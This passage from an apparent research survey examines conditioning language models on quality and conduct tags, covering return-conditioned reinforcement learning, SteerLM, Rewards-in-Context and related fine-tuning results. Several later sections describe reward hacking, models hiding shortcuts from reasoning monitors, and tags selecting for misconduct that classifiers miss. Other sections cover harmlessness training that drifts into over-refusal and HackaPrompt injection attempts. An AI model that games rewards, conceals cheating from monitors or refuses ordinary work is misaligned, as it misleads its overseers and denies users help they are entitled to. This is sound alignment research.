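The highest label often did not give the best results. After training on code alone, the model scored 36.0 on HumanEval with the "high" label and 44.8 with "medium-low", while a model trained the ordinary way scored 35.6. Only about 3.5% of the code collection had the top score, and Cui and colleagues found that this part tended towards templated examples in a narrow style.

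The model's programs suggest that it had learned to associate "high" with longer code. On MBPP, its programs averaged 1,474 characters after "high" and 915 after "medium-low". About 12% of the "high" programs failed because they imported something the test system didn't have, compared with 4% of the "medium-low" programs. In an earlier version of the test, on the model in the table, "high" also led it to give functions longer, more descriptive names. The tests call each function by a fixed name, and nearly all of the 58% of programs that used a different name failed. Among programs with the right name, 54% passed, slightly more than the 50% without a label.

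The researchers fixed this by supplying the function's name, but the results were still odd, with "low" scoring 61.5, "high" 59.4 and no label 52.1. Part of the benefit probably comes from having any label at all, since even "low" helps and only the selected mathematics and code documents had labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because a run that labelled every document reached an average of 53.2, about the same as the best result in the table, and because the level clearly mattered on mathematics.

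Cui and colleagues designed the rubric for general text, and they suspect that it rates code highly for being conventional. This is a problem for the premise that a label measures the quality it names. In mathematics, "high" meant something close to skill, but in code it partly meant that a program was long and polished in style.

As with conduct tags, models still benefited from the lower-level text that a filter would discard. Models trained only on top-level mathematics documents began to perform worse after enough training, while those also trained on the next one or two levels kept improving.

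### Smaller gains later in training

The labels helped less in fine-tuning. On three sets of examples, average scores rose from 36.5 to 37.7, from 49.2 to 50.0 and from 43.7 to 45.4. Developers select fine-tuning data carefully, so most of it is already good and the fraction in Bayes' rule is close to 1. On the third set, Cui and colleagues had the judge compare examples in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, which separated them better and raised the average to 46.1.

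Further training of a strong model gave a more mixed result. A 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens scored 92.1 on GSM8K. After more training on mathematics, it scored 78.3 without labels and 87.5 with them, so the labels reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

A label may also lose influence over the course of a document. Castillo and colleagues show that a label helps a model predict the coming text only to the extent that it carries information the earlier text doesn't. By the third page of an essay, for example, the quality is usually clear from the earlier pages. They counter this in training by splicing together pieces of different documents, which makes the earlier text less useful for predicting what comes next.

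None of the judge's five axes concerns conduct. Accuracy is the closest, but a text can be accurate about how to commit a crime. A memo explaining the side letter in the accounting example could score well for expertise, facts and efficiency, so honest and dishonest text can both get the high label. Cui and colleagues' benchmarks test ability, so their results don't show whether the label changed the model's conduct.

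### Agents that ask for a high return

Introspective Training adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions and receives rewards, whose sum over a run is called the return. Most methods work out which actions lead to a high return. In 2019, "upside-down reinforcement learning" made the return an input instead. Its model learns from past runs to predict which action was taken, given the situation and the return that followed. To get good behaviour, the user inputs a high return.

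In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built such an agent from the kind of network used in language models. Its input is a sequence of returns, situations and actions. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the return still to come. Later agents take targets for both reward and cost.

One test of the Decision Transformer required an agent to pick up a key, cross an empty room and open a door. The training data were 1,000 runs of random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time. An agent that imitated all the runs succeeded 1.4% of the time. The Decision Transformer, conditioned on success, succeeded 71.8% of the time, and an agent that imitated only the successful runs succeeded 69.9% of the time.

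Selection worked about as well as conditioning there, but it did much worse than conditioning when data were scarce. On the video game Pong, imitating only the best 10% of the data scored 2.5 and conditioning on the return scored 106.1, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Like the mathematics model that trained on several levels of quality, the Decision Transformer could learn how the game works from poor runs without having to imitate them at test time.

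### When the request provably works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when an agent achieves the return the user requests. Their proof has three conditions:

- Coverage: from any starting situation, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of past runs achieved the requested return.
- Near-determinism: each action has a predictable result, with exceptions at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time.
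- Consistency: the request falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each run has $H$ steps, then with unlimited data the average shortfall between the requested and achieved return is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

Without randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero and the agent achieves the requested return, however rare that return was in past runs. With even a little randomness, rarity matters a great deal. Suppose runs last 10 steps, the highest possible return is 10, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. If a tenth of past runs reached the target, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only one in a thousand did, the bound is about 100, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return.

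Limited data make rare targets even harder. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a fully predictable task of $H$ steps in which an agent needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ past runs to learn the better first move. For 20 steps, that is about ten billion runs. The usual methods of reinforcement learning don't need so many because they learn the value of individual steps and can combine them.

Conditioning on a return can't, in general, combine the good parts of different examples, even with unlimited data. Suppose some doctors diagnose well and treat badly, while others do the reverse, and a judge gives every case report a middling grade. No report shows both skills, so the model has no top-grade examples to learn from, although the data contain both good diagnoses and good treatment. A grade for the whole report also doesn't show which part was good. A model might still combine the parts,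 as in Abreu and colleagues' account of chained facts, but that would depend on how it generalises.

### A high return that came from luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a small example in which conditioning fails no matter how much data the agent has. The agent chooses once between a safe option, which always pays 1, and two gambles. One gamble is equally likely to pay 1 or lose 6, so it loses 2.5 on average. The other never pays exactly 1.

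Suppose the data contain 300 runs, 100 for each choice. A return of 1 followed the safe option 100 times and the first gamble 50 times. An agent asked for a return of 1 imitates these 150 runs, so it gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The agent was asked for 1 and could have got it every time without gambling. It gambles because the 50 gambles labelled 1 in its data are all wins, and the 50 losses have a different label. The proportions would be the same with three million runs.

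Raising the target reward can lower the average reward an agent gets. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with a number filled in for illustration, one option always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. An agent asked for 0.9 chooses the first option, but an agent asked for 1 always chooses the second and averages 0.1.

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about the run's chance events. They therefore group similar runs and label each run with its group's average return. Every run of the first gamble is then labeled −2.5, whether it won or lost, and a request for a return of 1 matches only the safe option. With these labels, their agent averaged 1.0 on the gambling task, compared with −0.02 for an agent conditioned on raw returns.

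For text, how much luck matters depends on where the label comes from. A label based on results, such as whether a share tip made money, would teach a model to imitate reckless advisers who happened to be right. A chess rating is safer because it averages over many games. A judge that reads the text, like Cui and colleagues', scores something the writer controls, but the judge's mistakes can act like luck. If 3.5% of documents receive the top score, and mistaken top scores amount to 1% of all documents, more than a quarter of the top group doesn't belong there.

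### Asking for more than the data hold

The top IQ band that Dearnaley proposes in *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* is 175–180. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, only about one person in 3.5 million scores above 175, so a classifier that estimates IQ from writing would have almost no confirmed examples of the band to learn from.

If no training text carries the label, coverage is zero and the proof no longer applies. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because it gives zero divided by zero. The output then depends entirely on how the network responds to a label it has never trained on. If each band had its own token, the token for an unused band would keep its arbitrary starting values and mean nothing. Dearnaley writes the bands as numbers, which at least gives the model a trend to continue. The chess model that blends a "weak"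 and a "strong" token could extrapolate in a similar way. A rating of 3500 would give the weak token a weight of −0.2 and the strong token 1.2. The model would still choose a move, but no game in its training data used that blend.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that agents can extrapolate. On the video game Seaquest, they could prompt the Decision Transformer with a higher return than any in its training data, and they conclude that it is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But its average score on that game was only 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, so this is a much easier test than going beyond the best human writing.

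Extrapolating to higher labels also amplifies whatever the labels measured. In Cui and colleagues' code experiment, programs grew longer and relied more on outside libraries as the label rose from "medium-low" to "high", while fewer of them worked. A sixth level above "high" would probably have continued these trends. An IQ label estimated from prose might teach the model that cleverer writers use rarer words and longer arguments, and a request for 175–180 could exaggerate these habits without improving the reasoning. The model might also predict such text as if an AI had written it, which would affect its conduct as well as its skill.

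## Quality and harmlessness labels used together in fine-tuning

Several teams have fine-tuned models on responses labeled with both a quality score and a harmlessness score, then requested high values of both. These experiments come closest to directly testing joint conditioning. Unlike the original proposal, they add the tags after pretraining, when the model already has most of its abilities. The harmlessness they measure also often amounts to refusing requests.

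### Refusal and restraint

Suppose the finance director from the accounting example asks for a side letter that hides a right of return. Writing a good one would help with a fraud, so the harmless response is to refuse. For requests like this, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict almost by definition. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* notes that "a perfectly helpful model will follow even the most malicious instructions".

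If the director only asks how to raise reported profit, the model has nothing to refuse. The answer about the Hartley contract is useful and honest, and the model shows good conduct in how it does the task. Joint tagging needs this second kind of conduct, restraint, because a refusal shows no skill. Programming is a clear example, since a login page can be both secure and functional. *INDICT* describes a system in which one critic reviews a model's code for security and another reviews it for helpfulness.

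A test that mainly rewards refusal will show a trade-off with helpfulness even if the model has learned both tags perfectly, so such a trade-off is weak evidence against joint tagging.

### How SteerLM works

SteerLM, which researchers at NVIDIA introduced in 2023, trains a model on many labels at once:

1. People rate a set of responses on several attributes, and the developer trains an attribute predictor to reproduce their ratings.
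2. The predictor labels a collection of prompts and responses.
3. The developer fine-tunes a language model to produce each response given its prompt and labels.
4. The user sets the label values when using the model.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong et al., 2023) applied this to Meta's Llama 2 70B. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ratings for quality, toxicity, humor and creativity came from Open Assistant, an existing collection of conversations. A 13-billion-parameter model learned to predict all nine labels and applied them to the Open Assistant conversations, which became the training data for the 70B model.

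To request high quality and low toxicity together, the researchers set toxicity, humor and creativity to 0 and the other six labels to 4 when using the model. They compared it with a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, which rewards a model for responses that people are likely to prefer. The main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions, on subjects from writing to mathematics, from 1 to 10. They also used TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model assigns to true answers rather than false ones.

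| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| All nine labels | 7.54 | 56.1% |
| HelpSteer's five labels | 7.36 | 55.6% |
| Open Assistant's four labels | 6.90 | 53.9% |
| No labels | 6.29 | 49.3% |
| No labels, then RLHF | 7.21 | 50.4% |

Twelve volunteers also compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and SteerLM won 62.9% of its comparisons with the RLHF model. RLHF needed about five times as much computing as SteerLM. However, the RLHF model was trained on different human judgements, so SteerLM's lead may come from better ratings rather than from the tags.

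None of these tests measured toxicity. MT-Bench measures skill, not refusal or restraint. TruthfulQA comes closer to measuring restraint, because a model has to avoid repeating popular falsehoods, but doing well also takes knowledge. The results therefore show that a model can follow a request containing both kinds of label and write good answers, but not whether the toxicity label had any effect. Adding the four Open Assistant labels to the other five improved the scores slightly, but one of the four was quality, so the toxicity label may not have caused the improvement.

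Further tests left out single labels and showed how one label can limit the effect of another. Without the correctness label, the MT-Bench score fell to 6.92 and the reading level of the answers rose from 8.7 to 9.0 US school grades, so the model's text was more complex but less useful. Without the helpfulness label, TruthfulQA rose to 57.5% but MT-Bench fell to 7.17, so even these two closely related labels had slightly different effects.

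### Making the output match the request

SteerLM's fine-tuning doesn't check whether the model's own responses would match the values in the request. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the method does not explicitly enforce those values, and proposes SteerLM 2.0 to correct this.

It starts from the same rule that gives the effect of a single skill tag. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and requested attributes $a$, the model should follow

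$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The attribute predictor supplies the first factor, the probability that the response has the requested values. An ordinary fine-tuned model supplies the second, the probability of the response when no values are requested.

Sampling directly from this distribution is impractical, so SteerLM 2.0 trains a model to approximate it. The original SteerLM model, $Q'$, writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Each response gets the weight

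$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}.$$

Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for the original model being more likely to write some responses than others. The procedure scales the ten weights to add up to 1, then compares them with the shares that the model in training gives the same responses, corrected in the same way. If a response's scaled weight is 30% and the model gives it 10%, training makes that response more likely.

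With Llama 3 70B, two rounds of this raised the MT-Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28, using a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, scored 8.13, and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, scored up to 8.09. All these methods used the HelpSteer2 ratings, so this comparison is fairer than the one from 2023. SteerLM's lead is also much smaller. DPO did better on TruthfulQA, and PPO did better on AlpacaEval, a test of mostly simple requests. SteerLM 2.0 didn't do better than the original SteerLM on either test.

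The correction also hasn't been tested on a joint request for skill and conduct, because HelpSteer2's five attributes don't include toxicity. The researchers requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 for complexity and verbosity, because requesting 4 for those two gave worse responses.

Sampling would also be a problem if the requested combination were rare. If one response in a thousand were both highly skilled and well-behaved, ten samples would include such a response only about 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the procedure would still reinforce the best of ten unsuitable responses, because the weights always add up to 1.

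SteerLM can also damage fluency. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented it, and the resulting model drifted far from its starting model and had a very large perplexity, meaning that a reference model assigned its text very low probability. HelpSteer reported lower perplexity for SteerLM than for any of its baselines, so the problem may lie in the reimplementation, which differed from NVIDIA's version.

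### Requesting the maximum of both scores

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, conditioned Llama 2 7B directly on helpfulness and harmlessness scores, using a public collection of about 160,000 prompts and responses from Anthropic. Two reward models, programs trained to predict human judgements, scored every response. The researchers rescaled each score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added both scores after the prompt.

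Most responses had middling scores for quality and harmlessness, and few were near the best available combinations of the two. To add more of these, the researchers had the trained model write 20,000 new responses, requesting the maximum on one score and a random value on the other. They then trained it further on the old and new responses, removing a response only if both scores fell below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, so a very harmless but useless response could stay in.

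The user supplies two weights that add up to 1, and a formula turns them into target scores. With two objectives, the formula is

$$f_i(w_i) = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 2w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) + r_i^{\min} & \text{if } w_i < \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values of score $i$. Equal weights therefore request the maximum of both.

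The maximum was about 4 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, only about one response in 30,000 would score that high on one of them. If they were also independent, about one in a billion would score that high on both. A request for both maxima is therefore far off-distribution.

The model still produced usable responses to this extreme request. Yang and colleagues also tried two other formulas. With equal weights, the simplest sets each requested score to the average, and the other sets it about 1.7 standard deviations higher. Across the range of weights, the simplest formula did worst, and the other performed almost identically to the extreme one. Requesting above-average scores helped, but beyond some point requesting even higher ones probably made little difference.

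Plotting the average helpfulness and harmlessness for each pair of weights gives a trade-off curve. Yang and colleagues' curve was better than those of two reinforcement learning methods, and producing it took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for the more compute-intensive of the two. But putting more weight on one score still lowered the other. If the effects of the two tags simply combined, equal weights would give the best value of both scores at once.

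The ends of the curve don't show what each tag does alone. Setting a weight to zero means requesting the lowest possible score, so the "helpfulness" end is a request for a helpful and harmful response. A test with humor as a third score gives a slightly better comparison. Setting equal weights in that test meant requesting the maximum for all three scores, and the model balanced them well. Models trained by RLHF on one score tended to do better on that score and worse on the others.

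The harmlessness score in these tests largely measures refusal, because the collection includes many sensitive questions that are safest to decline. Some of the trade-off therefore comes from the task itself.

### Three markers and a headline score

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, gave Mistral-7B markers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The first stage was conditional fine-tuning on 114,000 examples, including some with two or three markers. The second stage trained the model on pairs of responses. For each objective, a response with rating $p_i$ earned

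$$g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the prompt requests the value } c_i \\ p_i & \text{if it makes no request} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how much a miss matters. The researchers took a weighted sum over the three objectives and trained the model to prefer the response with the higher total. This stage rewards matching the request, which the original SteerLM didn't do.

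The markers worked well one at a time. When Guo and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone, raising the requested value from 1 to 5 raised the MT-Bench score from 1.29 to 6.92. The model trained on all three objectives gave these results:

| Setting | Helpfulness (MT-Bench) | Honesty (HaluEval 2.0) | Harmlessness (HackaPrompt) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness marker at 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
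| Honesty marker at 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness marker at 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Headline result | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |

The headline result combines the best score on each of three tests, and each score came from a different marker rather than from a joint request. To get all three scores, a user would have to know in advance whether a prompt called for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. With any one marker, the average score was no higher than that of Curry-DPO, which trained on the same data without markers.

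The model scored about three points lower on MT-Bench with the harmlessness marker than with the helpfulness marker, even though MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions. Many of the harmlessness examples came from a set of 3,000 harmful instructions, each paired with a jailbreak prompt, so the model may well have learned to treat the marker as a sign of a dangerous request and respond warily.

The honesty marker lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.9. The honesty ratings came from a general collection of instructions, where a model can be honest while doing the task. This fits the idea that restraint is easier to combine with skill than refusal is. HaluEval 2.0 tests for false statements in ordinary answers, so, like TruthfulQA, it measures a mix of restraint and knowledge.

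Guo and colleagues tested refusal with HackaPrompt, a set of attempts to trick a model into disobeying its instructions. The test is imperfect because one of their grading prompts counts the reply "I have been PWNED" as harmless, although attackers in the HackaPrompt competition were trying to get models to say exactly that. A model that gives this reply has failed to resist the attack, even though the phrase itself does no damage.

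Guo and colleagues set the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness markers all to 5 only in a worked example, and they report no benchmark scores for that setting. In the example, a user asks how to hide money from law enforcement. With helpfulness and honesty at 5, the model suggests offshore accounts and shell companies. With harmlessness also at 5, it says that hiding money is illegal and recommends retirement accounts and tax planning. GPT-4 described the second response as very helpful, though it doesn't answer the question. The example shows that the harmlessness marker can override the other two on a dangerous request, but it doesn't show how well the model would do an ordinary task with all three at 5.

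### When one label stands in for the other

Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*, had Llama 2 Chat write several responses to each prompt and scored them for helpfulness and safety with the reward models that had helped align it. The two scores tended to rise together rather than trading off, with a correlation of 0.58. Helpful but unsafe responses were rare because Llama 2 Chat had already learned to prioritize safety.

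The scoring added to the overlap between the quality and harmlessness labels. One response declined to hurt the user and recommended professional help. The reward models rated it as extremely safe and extremely helpful, while a separate set of reward models rated it as unhelpful. If refusals count as helpful, asking a model for both qualities can produce refusals.

With most of the training methods, the safety tag had more influence on helpfulness than the helpfulness tag did. The exception was ExMATE, which trains the model to give a response high probability after its true tags and low probability after false ones. Even with ExMATE, raising the helpfulness tag raised the helpfulness score in only 65% of comparisons, or 60% when the separate reward models scored the responses, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the tags into the prompt of an untrained model had no useful effect.

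This is a problem for the assumption that labels measure what they name. A developer who wants independent tags for skill and conduct needs examples where the two differ, including skilled text that shows bad conduct, such as the side letter.

### Later methods

More recent work has improved the trade-offs without directly testing a joint maximum. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a single model to follow weights in the prompt. They report better results than Rewards-in-Context, including with weights not used in training. But the weights must add up to 1, and the training pushes the model's scores towards those weights. With two objectives, an even request is therefore 0.5 for each, and a user can't request the maximum of both.

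This design assumes that the objectives compete. He et al. illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who can either fish or gather wood, so time spent on one is taken from the other. Helpfulness and refusal compete in much the same way on a dangerous request. An accountant's skill and honesty usually don't compete, although an honest accountant has to turn down some profitable tricks.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) offer evidence in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* that some conflicts between attributes come from the method of control. They adjust a model's internal states along a separate learned direction for each attribute. A gate sets how strongly each adjustment applies to each token, and training pushes the directions toward right angles so that they interfere less.

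In one of their examples, a user asks how immigration has harmed the job market. A model steered only towards helpfulness may accept the assumption that it has, and one steered only away from bias may decline to answer. Their method applied both adjustments and produced an informative, less biased answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, it beat the other methods on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias simultaneously. The bias test measures whether a model avoids relying on stereotypes when it answers questions, not whether it refuses to answer. These results are encouraging for joint control, but the method doesn't use tags and the tests don't require much skill.

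Other researchers have moved away from numerical labels. *Controllable Safety Alignment* lets authorised users change a model's safety rules by editing a written description, and scores helpfulness and compliance with those rules together. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* combines safety and helpfulness in a single training objective. In *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, Mou, Luo and colleagues say that safety training still commonly makes models less useful. They train models to reason about safety and reflect on that reasoning, aiming for a better balance between safety and usefulness.

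### No pretraining run with both tags

No published pretraining run appears to have combined skill tags with conduct tags. Korbak and colleagues trained separate models for toxicity and code style, Cui and colleagues used a judge that rated quality but not conduct, and Maini and colleagues tagged harm but not skill.

The closest work is by Castillo and colleagues, who pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on 844 features at once. They took the features from patterns in another model's internal activity and grouped those with similar meanings. For each segment, the model receives a selection of features marked as present or absent in the text that follows, so it learns from many combinations. However, the features describe what a text contains, and no scorer rated the segments for skill or conduct.

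A user can also describe the wanted text in a sentence, which a small component translates into features. For descriptions that the component hadn't trained on, its output had an average similarity of 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match, to the features obtained from labelled examples. The model would therefore receive only an approximation of a request for "a skilled and honest accountant". The training text was a collection of educational web pages, which probably contains little skilled fraud.

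A developer could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They would run a quality judge and a conduct classifier over the same segments, train one model with both tags, and compare its output with neither tag, each tag alone, and both tags. The conduct label would be the harder part, because it would have to distinguish honest from dishonest ways of doing the same task. A classifier that only recognises dangerous subjects would give the Hartley answer and the side letter the same tag.

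## What training data contain under "skilled and well-behaved"

Before training a model on skill and conduct tags, a developer can label a corpus and count the segments that have both a high skill tag and a good conduct tag. If the labels are right, this count shows how many direct examples the model will have of what the user wants.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of setting both tags, as it does for one. For a passage $y$ that might follow the context $c$,

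$$P(y \mid c, \text{high}, \text{good}) = P(y \mid c)\,\frac{P(\text{high}, \text{good} \mid y, c)}{P(\text{high}, \text{good} \mid c)}.$$

As with a single tag, the fraction is how many times more likely than average the passage is to earn the label, which here means both tags at once. The denominator, the share of all passages in that context that earn both, is itself a product:

$$P(\text{high}, \text{good} \mid c) = P(\text{high} \mid c)\,P(\text{good} \mid \text{high}, c).$$

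Skilled text is rare almost everywhere, so $P(\text{high} \mid c)$ is usually small. The other factor, how often skilled writers behave well, could be close to 1 in an encyclopedia and close to 0 on a forum for scammers.

### Rare, unseen and infeasible pairs

A joint request can be off-distribution in three ways:

- A pair of tags is *rare* if only a few segments carry it. The denominator is small but above zero, so the formula still works, and the model has little text to learn from.
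- A pair is *unseen* if each tag occurs in the data but no segment carries both. Suppose everyone in a corpus who writes well about picking locks is a burglar, and the honest writers can barely open a padlock. A locksmith's manual would earn both tags, but the corpus doesn't contain one.
- A pair is *infeasible* if nothing achieves both. No letter can hide a right of return from the auditors and also be honest with them.

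Counting can't separate unseen pairs from infeasible ones, because the cell is empty either way. Telling them apart takes outside knowledge, such as the fact that locksmiths exist. A model that generalises well might write something like the locksmith's manual, but generalisation can't produce the honest letter. The user gets no warning in either case, because the model assigns probabilities to the next token whatever tags are set. It will still write a letter, but one that fails on skill, conduct or both.

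The same pair can be common in a corpus but infeasible in a particular context. Thousands of segments might show honest, expert accounting, yet none would help with a request for the side letter. A large cell is therefore reassuring only for requests like those answered in its segments. When the targets are numbers, such as a profit and a count of violations, infeasible pairs lie beyond the frontier of achievable ones.

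### A large cell and a small one

Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 segments. Experts wrote 10% of them, and 5% of segments involve misconduct, among experts and everyone else alike.

| | Good conduct | Misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| **Other** | 855,000 | 45,000 | 900,000 |

The training data contain 95,000 segments tagged both skilled and well-behaved, nearly as many as the skill tag selects by itself, so a request for both is clearly in-distribution. Skill and conduct are independent here, so selecting for expertise leaves the misconduct rate at 5%, and selecting for good conduct leaves the share of experts at 10%.

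Now suppose the data are records of salespeople trying to meet a monthly target, and 950 of the 1,000 successes involved misleading a customer (these numbers are also invented). A model asked only for success will mostly imitate salespeople who misled customers. If it is asked for good conduct as well, it has 50 examples to work from.

Those 50 may also be poor examples. If honest salespeople met the target only in months when demand was unusually high, the examples reflect good luck as well as good conduct. A model that imitates them will be honest but will miss the target in an ordinary month. Paster and colleagues found the same problem with gambles that happened to succeed.

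### Misconduct that the classifier misses

The discussion so far has assumed perfect labels. Real classifiers miss some misconduct, and they probably miss more of it when the writer is skilled. For example, anyone can see what is wrong with typing a bigger number in the profit line, but an experienced auditor might miss the side letter.

Let $m$ be the rate of misconduct in a group and $q$ the fraction of it that the classifier misses. If the classifier never flags honest text by mistake, the share of "good" segments that hide misconduct is

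$$\frac{mq}{1 - m + mq}.$$

Suppose the classifier misses 60% of experts' misconduct and 20% of everyone else's. The last row applies the experts' miss rate to the sales records.

| Group | Misconduct | Missed | Segments tagged "good" | Of these, hidden misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert text | 5% | 60% | 98,000 | 3,000 (3.1%) |
| Other text | 5% | 20% | 864,000 | 9,000 (1.0%) |
| Successful sales | 95% | 60% | 620 | 570 (92%) |

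With the conduct tag fixed at "good", moving the skill tag from low to high raises the share of hidden misconduct from 1.0% to 3.1%. Requesting both high skill and good conduct still improves on requesting high skill alone, which draws on text with 5% misconduct, but only because it excludes misconduct the classifier could detect. The conduct tag does not reduce hidden misconduct, which makes up 3.0% of all expert text and 3.1% of expert text tagged "good".

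A joint tag can select for skilled concealment. The model learns that "expert, good" precedes text that is either honest or dishonest in a way that escapes notice, and it has no examples of an expert being caught. A developer who checks the output with the same classifier that supplied the tags, as Korbak and colleagues did, may find no misconduct.

An average of 3.1% might be tolerable, but it includes many contexts where nobody has a reason to cheat. Where cheating helps, the figure could be closer to that for the sales records, where 92% of the "successful, good" examples are successful lies, so the joint request mostly teaches the model to deceive customers without being noticed.

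### What better labels would change

A more accurate classifier would largely solve the problem for the expert text. If it missed 5% of experts' misconduct instead of 60%, hidden misconduct would fall from 3.1% of the joint cell to about 0.3%. With the same improvement, hidden misconduct would still make up 49% of the joint cell for the sales records. Reducing that to 3.1% would require a classifier that missed only about one lie in 600, and even a perfect classifier would leave only the 50 clean successes. When success usually comes through misconduct, a developer needs more examples of honest success as well as better labels.

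Many writers of old text were already trying to fool a careful reader, even though, as Dearnaley points out, they can't adapt to the classifier. A classifier given only the information an auditor had may make the same mistake as the auditor. It would do better with information from outside the text, such as a later court judgment, corrected accounts or a retraction. Such records exist for only a small part of what people write, and they cover only misconduct that somebody discovered.

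When a model generates the text, a developer can also train that model to disclose what influenced its answers. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tested this in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning* on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route that its developers didn't intend. They gave models questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of them, and trained the models to acknowledge a hint's influence. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the hinted wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of the responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88% from models without the earlier training.

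That training made cheating visible without removing the incentive to cheat. After the reinforcement learning, the models acknowledged the hints' influence 94% of the time. This would still help with tagging, because a classifier can correctly label a shortcut that the writer admits to, but it doesn't help with text that people have already written.

Training can also make shortcuts harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, separate from any production model, in which training penalised the shortcuts that a model discussed in its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable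 run without this penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Google's case is only an analogy because it involved a training penalty, not a tag. Both methods favour text that a monitor does not flag, but a penalty acts on a model that keeps producing new behaviour, so concealment can grow during training. A tag sorts text that already exists. It can raise the share of concealed misconduct only to the level found in the text tagged both skilled and well-behaved, unless the developer has the model write new examples, tags them and trains on them, which repeats the selection.

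thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors, to keep the model's reasoning useful for spotting misalignment. A developer who uses tags could follow a similar rule by keeping one conduct classifier out of the labelling and using it only to test the finished model. This would help only if the two classifiers miss different things.

### Quality and toxicity in books and on the web

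In the invented corpus, experts were assumed to misbehave as often as everyone else. The best available check of that assumption against real pretraining data is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which scored documents for quality and toxicity in the Pile and in C4, a cleaned snapshot of the web from 2019. Highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones, and low-quality and high-quality documents barely differed in profanity, toxicity or sexual content.

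Books explain much of this. They had more profane, toxic and sexual content than other sources but also high predicted quality, since a well-edited novel may have violent characters who swear. Length may also contribute, because a long document has more room for an offensive passage. Highly toxic documents were 2.5 times as long as average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. Tagging each sentence instead of the whole document would separate a novel's offensive passages from the rest of its text.

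The researchers also trained models with one source left out at a time. Removing books reduced toxic output by about 6%, and removing Wikipedia increased it by about 4%. Both sources score highly for quality, so a high-quality tag would cover both text that makes models more toxic and text that makes them less so. Filtering out low-quality documents made models more toxic, but so did filtering out the *highest*-quality ones, and the researchers conclude that a single quality score can't account for this.

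The relationship between conduct and quality also depends on which kind of conduct the label measures. In C4, high-quality documents contained more names than average but fewer email addresses, postal addresses and phone numbers. A privacy tag would therefore mark high-quality documents as badly behaved if it counted names, but would tend to mark them as well-behaved if it counted phone numbers. Korbak and colleagues used a detector that counted both names and phone numbers.

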